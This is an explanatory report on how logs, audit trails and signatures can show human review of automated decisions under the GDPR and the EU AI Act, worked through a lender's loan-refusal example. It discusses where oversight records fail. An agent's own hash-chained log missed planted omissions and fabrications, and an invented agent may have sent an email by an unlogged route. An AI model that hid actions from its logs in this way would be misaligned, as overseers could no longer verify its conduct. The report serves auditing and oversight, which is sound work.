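# Logging and record-keeping duties as evidence of human review of AI decisions

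## What the law asks records to show about human review

Several laws require firms and public bodies to keep records of what their automated systems do and who approved the result. Regulators, courts and auditors use those records to judge whether a person reviewed a decision or only clicked "approve". For example, a lender's AI system recommends refusing a loan, an employee presses "confirm", and the lender's software stores a one-line entry with the recommendation, the employee's user name and the time. How much that entry proves about the employee's role in the refusal depends on what the law means by review and what other records the lender kept.

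The stored line belongs to a log, a record of events that a system writes automatically as they happen. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the word in the same sense. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires certain systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)". An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who created, changed, deleted or approved something, kept so that others can reconstruct what happened. If a supervisor rewrote the reason for the refusal that afternoon, the audit trail would hold the old reason, the new one, the supervisor's name and the time of the change. An electronic signature is a mark that a person applies to an electronic record, intending to be bound by it as by a signature in ink. Typing a password for a particular approval can serve as such a mark. It is less clear whether pressing a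 "confirm" button alone can, since anyone at an unlocked computer can press it.

The AI Act splits its duties between providers and deployers, and the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, publishes both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a lender buys its system from a software company, the lender is the deployer and the software company is the provider. A lender that builds the system and runs it under its own name is both. The logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in a use or product category that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment.

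### Why a nominal sign-off matters in law

A nominal sign-off is an approval from a person who did not examine the case. The lender is most likely to run into trouble over one under data protection law. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

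Human review can help the lender at two points. If the employee actually made the decision, the refusal was not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the decision was automated and the lender relies on the contract exception, the applicant can ask for a person to look at the case afresh. A click without examination seems insufficient in both cases, but the Article does not define "solely". Recital 71 of the preamble, which the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives as an example the automatic refusal of an online credit application "without any human intervention". A lender who reads this literally could argue that a click counts as intervention.

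EU data protection regulators read Article 22 as a rule that firms cannot escape by staging human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a similar approach. It replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, and under the new wording a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. In late January 2026, the official text showed the new wording as in force only for making such regulations.

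OQ's case bears on how much protection a formal human decision gives. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that where a score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of Article 22 being circumvented.

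In this ruling, the judges placed the decision with the credit agency and did not say how much work a bank's employee must do before a decision stops being solely automated. But their reasoning depended on a pattern across many applications, which no entry for a single loan could have shown. A court might well examine the same kind of pattern at a lender whose own staff confirm nearly every refusal.

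The judgment also explains why the lender's records matter. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a lender can breach it even if the applicant never invokes it. The controller (the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness. A lender that answers a complaint by saying "a person decided this" will need evidence, and Article 22 does not list what evidence would be enough.

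The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the Article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The 2016 wording stands until the two institutions agree on a text.

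*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Providers must also supply the system to deployers in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

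These requirements all concern what a reviewer is able to do. A lender's system could meet every one of them even if its reviewer never opened a file. Article 14 requires human review in each case for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by traits such as their faces), but not for credit. The deployer may not act on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, asylum and border control.

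Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is difficult to enforce. The concern about context applies to the loan desk, where the lender, not the software provider, sets how many applications a reviewer must clear in an hour.

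### Five claims of review

When the lender tells a regulator that "a person reviewed this refusal", the sentence can stand for any of five claims.

1. The system recorded an approval. For the lender, this means that the log holds a "confirm" entry for this application. A person need not have been involved at all, since a script that confirms a batch of refusals overnight can leave the same entry.
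2. The named person gave it. The employee whose user name appears in the log pressed the button herself. A colleague did not do it from her computer, and the team does not share one account.
3. That person had the case material open. The applicant's income, debts and bank statements were on her screen when she confirmed. She was not working from a list of names with a "confirm" button beside each.
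4. That person examined it. She read the material and weighed the recommendation against it, closely enough that she could have noticed, say, that the system had counted a debt the applicant had already repaid.
5. That person's judgment could have changed the outcome. Had she thought the refusal wrong, she had the authority, the time and a working button to grant the loan, and the lender would have let her decision stand.

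If nobody has tampered with the log, the lender's single line establishes claim 1. It also gives some support to claim 2, but how much depends on how the lender controls its accounts. It provides no evidence about claims 3, 4 or 5. The line is therefore consistent with a nominal sign-off, in which claims 1 and 2 are true and only claim 4 has to be false.

Claims 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Software can record that a file was open but not that anyone read it, since a bank statement can be on the screen while the reviewer answers her email. Claim 5 concerns the reviewer's position in the organisation more than her conduct on the day. One employee may study every page but have no power to grant a loan that the system has marked for refusal, perhaps because her manager reverses all such approvals, while another may have full authority but never look at the file. Regulators read Article 22 as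 requiring both examination and authority, so a lender that proves only one is still exposed on the other.

A thin record also does not show that no review took place. The employee may have read a paper file or discussed the application with a colleague before using the computer, and the log would look the same as if she had done neither. But the lender has to demonstrate its own compliance, so the missing evidence is mostly its problem.

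### IOSCO's levels of human involvement

Financial supervisors have their own terms for human involvement in automated decisions. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. The toolkit covers capital markets, not consumer loans, but its four levels of human involvement, set out in a legal bulletin on Mondaq, can easily be applied to the lender.

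| Level | What the AI system can do | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | It cannot act on its own output; a person uses the output or ignores it | The employee decides each application and may consult the recommendation |
| Human in the loop | It acts only if a person approves | The refusal goes out after the employee presses "confirm" |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The refusal goes out that evening unless the employee stops it |
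| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement | The refusal goes out at once |

The lender in the example has a human in the loop for every application, because the phrase describes how the process is designed. An employee who spends twenty minutes on one file and then confirms the next forty without opening them has been "in the loop" for all forty-one. A policy document that uses the phrase shows that the software was meant to wait for an approval, but not what review, if any, came before the approval in a given case.

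There can be even less evidence of review when a human is on the loop, because the employee approves a decision by doing nothing. An employee who checked the refusal and agreed with it may leave the same trace as one who never looked at it.

In the passages that Mondaq quotes, IOSCO warns that human overseers may be prone to automation bias and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It wants firms to consider whether the overseer has the necessary capabilities and knowledge of the system. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) notes that IOSCO's next piece of work will look at firms' practices, including record-keeping.

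Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that other officials, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They consider overall accountability more important. They may be right about how a bank should govern such systems, but the lender would still have to answer under Article 22 for refusing an individual applicant.

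### Four sets of record-keeping duties

Four legal regimes supply most of the records that someone might use as evidence for the five claims. The AI Act's logging rules require providers of high-risk AI systems to build in the capacity to record events, so that others can trace how a system functioned, spot risks and monitor it in use. The Act separately requires deployers, including the lender, to keep the system's logs and monitor its performance.

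The US rules in 21 CFR Part 11 apply to companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as makers of drugs and medical devices, when they keep legally required records electronically. The FDA wrote the rules in the 1990s so that it could trust electronic records and signatures as it trusted paper records and handwritten signatures. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and its record-keeping rules let supervisors reconstruct orders and look for market abuse or disorderly trading.

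Neither Part 11 nor the trading rules apply to the lender's loan desk. They are useful comparisons because drug makers and trading firms have worked under them for years, and because each covers in detail something the lender's log line doesn't show. Part 11 covers what ties a signature to a person, and the trading rules cover whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

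## Choosing the records that could settle a claim of review

Before opening the logs, anyone checking the lender's statement that "a person reviewed this refusal" has to decide which of the five claims the statement makes. Someone who starts with the logs can easily end up testing whichever claim the logs support. For example, they might confirm that an approval was recorded (claim 1) when the question was whether the employee examined the case (claim 4).

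Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out a method for avoiding this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They write about AI agents, programs that take actions such as sending emails on a user's behalf, but most of the method seems to apply to the loan desk too. They adapted it from auditing, where practitioners ask before accepting an engagement whether suitable criteria exist and whether they will be able to obtain the evidence.

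### Stating the claim first

Under this method, four things have to be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the actions had to meet, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict.

A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails at this stage, before anyone has read a record. Trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

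An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that every action met the policy. It is contradicted if the records establish that even one genuine action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

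The lender could rewrite its statement like this: "For every refusal letter sent in March 2026, a credit officer signed in under her own name, opened the application file and confirmed the refusal before the letter went out, as version 2 of our refusals policy requires." An auditor could test that against the loan software's log, the sign-in records and the mailing company's list of letters. The new wording covers claims 1 to 3 for a whole month of refusals, and a reader can now see that it leaves out claims 4 and 5.

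A lender could also adopt a policy that requires only a "confirm" entry, and its logs would then easily support the claim. The method tests whether an organisation followed its stated policy. Zhao and colleagues treat legal compliance as a separate judgment, so a verdict of "supported" would not settle whether the lender's policy amounts to human intervention under Article 22.

### "A person approves every external email"

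Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". No real agent produced the records, and the researchers have not tested the method in practice.

The firm's policy, P-7, requires a grant for each email that carries an attachment to an outside address. A grant is a permission issued and recorded by software called an authorization server. Each grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email leaves, though one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The rewritten claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than what the firm said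 because it leaves out emails without attachments.

Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through logs the deliveries. The case then goes through five states of the evidence, A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any outside domain. The auditor cannot settle the claim about March because a configuration does not record any emails. A lender's policy document that contains the phrase "human in the loop" has the same weakness.

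State B concerns a single email, tx-19. At 10:02:11, the authorization server recorded that user Alvarez had approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash, and the agent's log contains the same grant number. These records from three systems match, so this email met the policy. The auditor still has to match every other delivery in March before calling the claim supported.

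State C is the closest to the lender's log line. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the chat interface but no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the authorization server's log, which the case assumes is complete, has no grant either. This one email is enough to contradict the claim, which covers the whole of March.

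The logged confirmation is not enough to support the claim, because it shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account. Under a similar rule in a draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues quote, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict is only that the approval P-7 requires does not exist, and Alvarez may still have fully intended to send the email.

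The lender's "confirm" entry is also an interface confirmation, written by the software whose use is in question. It counts as an approval only if the lender's policy treats it as one, which is one reason to establish what the policy says before reading the log.

In State D, the entry for another email, tx-31, has no grant number, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the auditor reports the email as undecidable rather than as a violation. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

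In State E, the agent's signed log passes every check for tampering. It contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway logged four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it does not log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but the case is still undecidable because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and nobody can yet tell who sent this one.

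Even for tx-19, where everything matches, the records do not show what Alvarez understood or whether Alvarez opened the attachment before approving. Zhao and colleagues list the approver's understanding as something this kind of claim cannot establish, however complete the records are. They add that a log of confirmations is not evidence that an overseer understood the system's limitations or stayed aware of automation bias, both of which Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to make possible.

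They advise organisations to have people approve defined batches of actions through the authorization server, since confirming each action separately may itself invite automation bias. That may be sensible for emails. At a loan desk, one approval covering forty refusals would be just as easy to check, but it would look much more like a nominal sign-off.

### Unaltered logs and complete logs

Firms often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These logs make later changes to an entry detectable, usually through a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Here is a chain of three entries from the lender's log, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

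| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:01, refusal of loan 501 confirmed | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | 09:02, refusal of loan 502 confirmed | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | 09:14, refusal of loan 503 confirmed | e40 | 2b9 |

Suppose the applicant for loan 502 complains, and someone at the lender changes 09:02 to 09:12 so that the employee appears to have spent eleven minutes on the file instead of one. The hash of entry 2 changes, say from e40 to 91d, but entry 3 still contains e40. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

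A person who controls the whole log can avoid detection by recalculating entry 3 as well. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash held by another party, guards against this. If the mailing company had received 2b9 on the day, the last code in the rewritten chain would not match its copy. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows that the entries came from the key holder. It gives less protection when the lender holds the key, because the lender can sign a rewritten log.

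These checks cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the software refused loan 504 without any confirmation and wrote no entry, the three entries would still match each other, the signature and the checkpoint. If an overnight script wrote "confirmed" beside loan 503, the hashes would also protect that false entry, just as they would a true one.

Zhao and colleagues cite a preprint by Dai and colleagues that tested this on the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over the log the software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect from how hash chains work.

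The paper also proves the general point by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In one, a person approved every refusal. In the other, one refusal went out without approval and the lender did not log it. If the lender's log is identical in both, no rule that uses only that log can correctly return "supported", because it would return the same answer for the second history, where that answer is wrong. The argument seems to extend to claim 4. If an employee who reads the file and one who ignores it leave identical records, those records cannot show which of them made the decision.

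An auditor needs an independent record of the same event, from a system that the party under examination does not control, and checks each record against the other. Suppose the mailing company's list has 412 refusal letters for March and the lender's log has 409 confirmations, of which 408 match a letter. The auditor tests whether the log is complete by looking for a confirmation for every letter, and finds four letters without one. Checking the log against the letters tests whether the logged events really happened, and turns up one confirmation with no letter.

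The four unmatched letters contradict the lender's claim if the log of confirmations is complete. If the lender can show that the log lost entries that month, the letters don't settle the claim either way. One proven exception is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires records that would have shown any exception.

A record's independence depends on who is being examined. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. The proofs treat the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so both logs count as independent. But a regulator or a refused applicant is checking the lender as a whole. If the lender controls all three logs, a record from an outside company is stronger evidence than another internal one. The proofs also assume that each logged approval came from the account holder, which isn't guaranteed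 if people share a log-in.

### Whether the reviewer could have intervened

Claim 5, that the reviewer's judgment could have changed the outcome, needs different records from the earlier claims. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposed a criterion for when a record can answer a question like this. The criterion covers yes-or-no findings about specific events and how they relate to each other, but not whether a system is fair or explainable.

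According to the criterion, a record needs two features. The first is typing, which connects the recorded event to the legal category at issue. The entry "user 118, status 4, 09:02" lacks typing because it does not identify status 4 as a refusal of credit. The second is the relation the finding depends on, such as user 118 having authority over this application at 09:02. Janssen argues that a record with neither feature can raise a suspicion but cannot establish the finding, even if the record is tamper-evident.

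One of his four worked examples is the question "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had authority at the point of decision and enough time to act. An ordinary action log shows that the system carried out the decision, but not whether anyone had the power to override it or how long they had to do so. At a minimum, there also needs to be a record of who held what authority at that moment, linked to the time available to intervene.

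For loan 502, this would mean an entry showing that the employee had authority to approve loans of that size on that date, and another showing how long she had the refusal before it went out. If it went out two seconds after it reached her screen, she probably had no real chance to stop it, whatever her job title.

Janssen says these features are necessary but not sufficient. A record can have both and still be incomplete, selective or false. The lender's system may list the employee as having full authority even though her manager reverses every loan she grants.

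Janssen's argument is close to true by definition, because he assumes a log without information about authority and then shows that a question about authority can't be answered from it. He acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if the records organisations already keep have both typing and relations. His single-author technical report describes a planned experiment but no results. Three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one from action logs alone, one from logs that also show where information came from, and one from records with both typing and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. Until someone runs the experiment, the criterion is most useful as a checklist for reading a log.

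### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Zhao and colleagues' proofs assume that the independent systems accurately record what passes through them. Courts in England and Wales make a similar assumption about computers in general, and the Post Office cases show how it can fail.

Horizon was the accounting software in the branches that sub-postmasters ran for the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). There had been only 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. The software turned out to be faulty, and in May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions. Hash chains would not have protected the sub-postmasters, because they would have preserved Horizon's wrong figures unchanged.

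Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on whoever relied on a computer's output, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence that opened in January 2025. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the output inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the output.

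Parliament followed the Law Commission's recommendation and repealed the section, and courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. This presumption is rebuttable, so if the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software worked.

That much is hard to show. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) how people can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The presumption does not reflect expert opinion either. Mason (2025) noted in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that technologists and computer scientists do not accept that all software processes are reliable.

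It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knew of no case in which anyone had quoted the presumption against a sub-postmaster, but notes that people have described it as reversing the burden of proof in effect. Failures to disclose evidence about Horizon also kept defendants from challenging the system effectively.

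Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried twice in 2026 to change the law. In February she proposed bringing back section 69, and in March she proposed abolishing the presumption. Under the March amendment, courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but otherwise they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said he had the impression from a meeting with the minister that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to the same source.

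The bill became law on 8 May as the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). On 9 September the Ministry of Justice still listed its call for evidence as closed and promised a summary of responses "in due course". The presumption therefore seems to stand, though it is unclear whether the procedural rules have changed since the debate.

The call for evidence concerned criminal trials, while a dispute about a refused loan would normally be a civil or regulatory matter. If a court did presume that the lender's software was working, it would accept that the software wrote the "confirm" entry at 09:02 because it received a confirmation at 09:02. The presumption would not establish who pressed the button or what that person had read. It could even help the applicant if the same log showed that nobody had opened her file.

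Whether any reform covers a log of approvals may also depend on how Parliament or the rule-makers classify it. The Ministry of Justice wanted to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to leave out material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. An approval log has features of both, since a person clicks and the software writes the entry. The ministry's examples of covered evidence include automated reports from records that hospital staff enter on handheld devices, which suggests that the lender's log would probably be covered too.

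## What the EU AI Act requires AI systems to log

The lender has a "confirm" entry because its loan software happens to record one. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require providers to build logging into high-risk AI systems, including those that score applicants for credit. But it does not list the events a credit system must record, so it does not clearly cover approvals. The lender could therefore give a regulator an Article 12 log that fully describes what the software did but contains nothing about the employee.

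### Article 12 paragraph by paragraph

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. This duty concerns design, so an inspector could check compliance by testing the software before any lender has bought it. Other Articles require companies to keep the resulting logs.

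Under paragraph 2, the system must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose;
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from systems already in use;
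- helping the deployer monitor how the system operates.

At the lender, a sudden rise in refusals after a software update would probably be relevant to all three. But the paragraph doesn't prescribe any fields, such as a user name, a time or a decision. It requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A provider that logs only each score and the version of the model that produced it could reasonably claim to comply, and so could a competitor that also logs who confirmed the refusal.

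Paragraph 2 arguably covers human review. If the lender's employees overturned a third of the refusals for self-employed applicants, the provider would want to know, because the pattern suggests a fault in the scoring. Overrides therefore seem relevant to post-market monitoring. The argument is harder to make when employees confirm the system's decisions. But Article 14 relies on human oversight to reduce a system's risks, so an employee who confirms every refusal within two seconds may be part of a risky situation. A provider could reject both arguments, and the paragraph does not settle the matter.

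Paragraph 3 sets minimum log fields, but only for remote biometric identification. Suppose a football stadium scans visitors' faces and compares them with photographs of banned fans. On 11 March 2028 the system flags a man at the gate, two staff members confirm the match, and a steward turns him away. The stadium's log would need at least four items.

| What the system must be able to record | Example entry |
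|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 11 March 2028, 13:00 to 17:30 |
| Reference database that the system searched | Banned fans, version 9 |
| Input data that led to a match | Camera image 2207 |
| People involved in verifying the result | User 31 and user 47 |

The user names are the only information about a reviewer that Article 12 requires in any log. The log need not include images that produced no match, so it may contain nothing about banned fans the system missed.

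### What two names in a biometric log prove

The log includes the names because Article 14(5) requires two people to verify the match separately before the stadium acts on it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight measures that the provider builds into the system or specifies for the deployer must ensure this. The safest design is probably software that withholds the alert from the stewards until two accounts have confirmed the match.

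The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Because the exception depends on a law, a police force cannot waive the rule on its own. Article 12(3) has no such exception, so a police system still seems to need a field for whoever verified the match. The field would hold one name if one officer did so, but the two Articles leave it unclear what it should hold if nobody did.

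The stadium's log would contain the same four required items for very different reviews. Users 31 and 47 may have sat in separate rooms, compared the photographs for a minute each and both concluded that this was the banned man. Or user 31 may have confirmed the match first, and user 47 may have pressed the button a second after the software displayed "already confirmed", which is hardly separate verification.

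Article 12(3) does not require the log to show when each reviewer started and finished, whether one could see the other's answer, or what either concluded. The log could hold the same two names whether both reviewers agreed or a supervisor overruled the other reviewer's doubts. It also does not have to show that either reviewer had the training or authority that Article 14(5) requires.

The start and end times record when the system was in use, not how long anyone spent reviewing image 2207. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, defines operational use as the continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. Under that definition, the stadium's entry covers the whole afternoon and every match in it.

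A provider may log more than the minimum. If it doesn't, the stadium's log is no better than the lender's as evidence that anyone reviewed the output before signing off, although the stadium needs two people to sign off.

### Interpreting, keeping and inspecting the logs

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use with the system. The instructions must describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers properly collect, store and interpret the logs. This should help auditors understand entries such as "user 118, status 4".

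Someone checking the lender should ask for the instructions before opening the log. The instructions may show that status 4 means "refusal sent", whether or not an employee approved it. They may also describe a field for the confirming user's name. If the lender's log lacks this field, the lender may not have collected everything the system could record, and it will have to explain why.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the records they keep under that law. Article 26 sets a matching duty for deployers.

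The provider's duty covers only logs under its control. If a software company runs the scoring system on its own servers, it may hold a log that the lender cannot alter, which would give anyone checking the lender an independent record. If the lender runs the software on its own machines, the software company may have no log. If the lender built the system itself, there may be no outside copy either.

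The log can also be deleted much sooner than the documents that describe the system. Under Article 18, the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after it puts the system on the market or into service. An investigator who arrives eight months after a refusal may find that the provider can still explain how its system works but has deleted its log of that refusal.

Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, whose mandate must include giving authorities this access. Article 21 does not give a refused applicant the same right.

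*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to give further powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It puts the AI Office in charge of certain systems, such as those where the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose AI model. Exceptions include some systems that financial institutions provide. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents. During an inspection, its officials can also ask staff to explain a record and can write down their answers.

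That last power could be useful where a log contains only a name. An official could ask user 47 what was on the screen and why the match looked right. User 47 would have a reason to describe the work favourably and may not remember one face among hundreds, but the answer would at least be about the examination itself.

### When the duties apply

None of these logging and oversight duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification. For AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponement mainly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting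 up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

The postponement did not change the wording of the duties. The amending regulation revises Articles 10, 11, 17, 25 and 27, but not Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no changes to the latter five, and its text of Article 12 matches the European Commission's earlier copy.

Two other changes could affect logging in some products, though neither affects credit scoring. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules that specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. Those rules may limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to the products concerned, which could narrow a medical device maker's logging, oversight and retention duties. Most of the Act's requirements will also no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements,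 including the one on keeping logs, into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The grace period in Article 111(2) matters more to the lender. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The lender could therefore be using a credit system without Article 12 logging well after December 2027, perhaps legally. Anyone who finds the log missing should ask when the provider first sold that model and whether it has redesigned it since.

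### The draft standards

Because Article 12 leaves so much open, technical standards will probably strongly influence what systems log. Providers do not have to follow them, but once the Official Journal of the EU cites a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Three draft standards are relevant.

The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, comes from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. CEN sent it to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on logging by AI systems, is at a similar stage. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), voting ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, with publication planned for 14 June 2027. prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements.

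The newest of the three, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. VDE, a German technology association, had earlier described a single standard that would cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, dates the separate oversight project to 11 March 2026. British and German drafts followed in the summer, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German consultation closed on 7 October. All three texts were drafts at these stages, so their wording may change.

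The oversight draft seems to address some of the gaps in the stadium's log. The table of contents that DIN published lists clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identification outputs, keeping manual reviewers independent, testing for automation bias, and documentation. These headings suggest that the committee wants more than two names, but they do not show which details a system would have to log.

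The logging draft focuses more on the machine. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft's examples of events to log include changes in sensor readings, processor use, accuracy and security status. A log built on those examples might show no fault even if an employee confirmed 400 refusals without opening a file.

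One of the draft's rules could help an applicant who complains late. If a hazardous situation involves irreversible harm, providers would have to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take longer than six months. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so the rule could cover some credit decisions, but it is unclear whether a wrongly refused loan would count as irreversible harm.

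### Whether an ordinary approval leaves an entry

Suppose the system recommends refusing loan 502 and the employee agrees, so she does not override or stop anything. It is hard to tell whether a system that follows the draft standards would log her approval.

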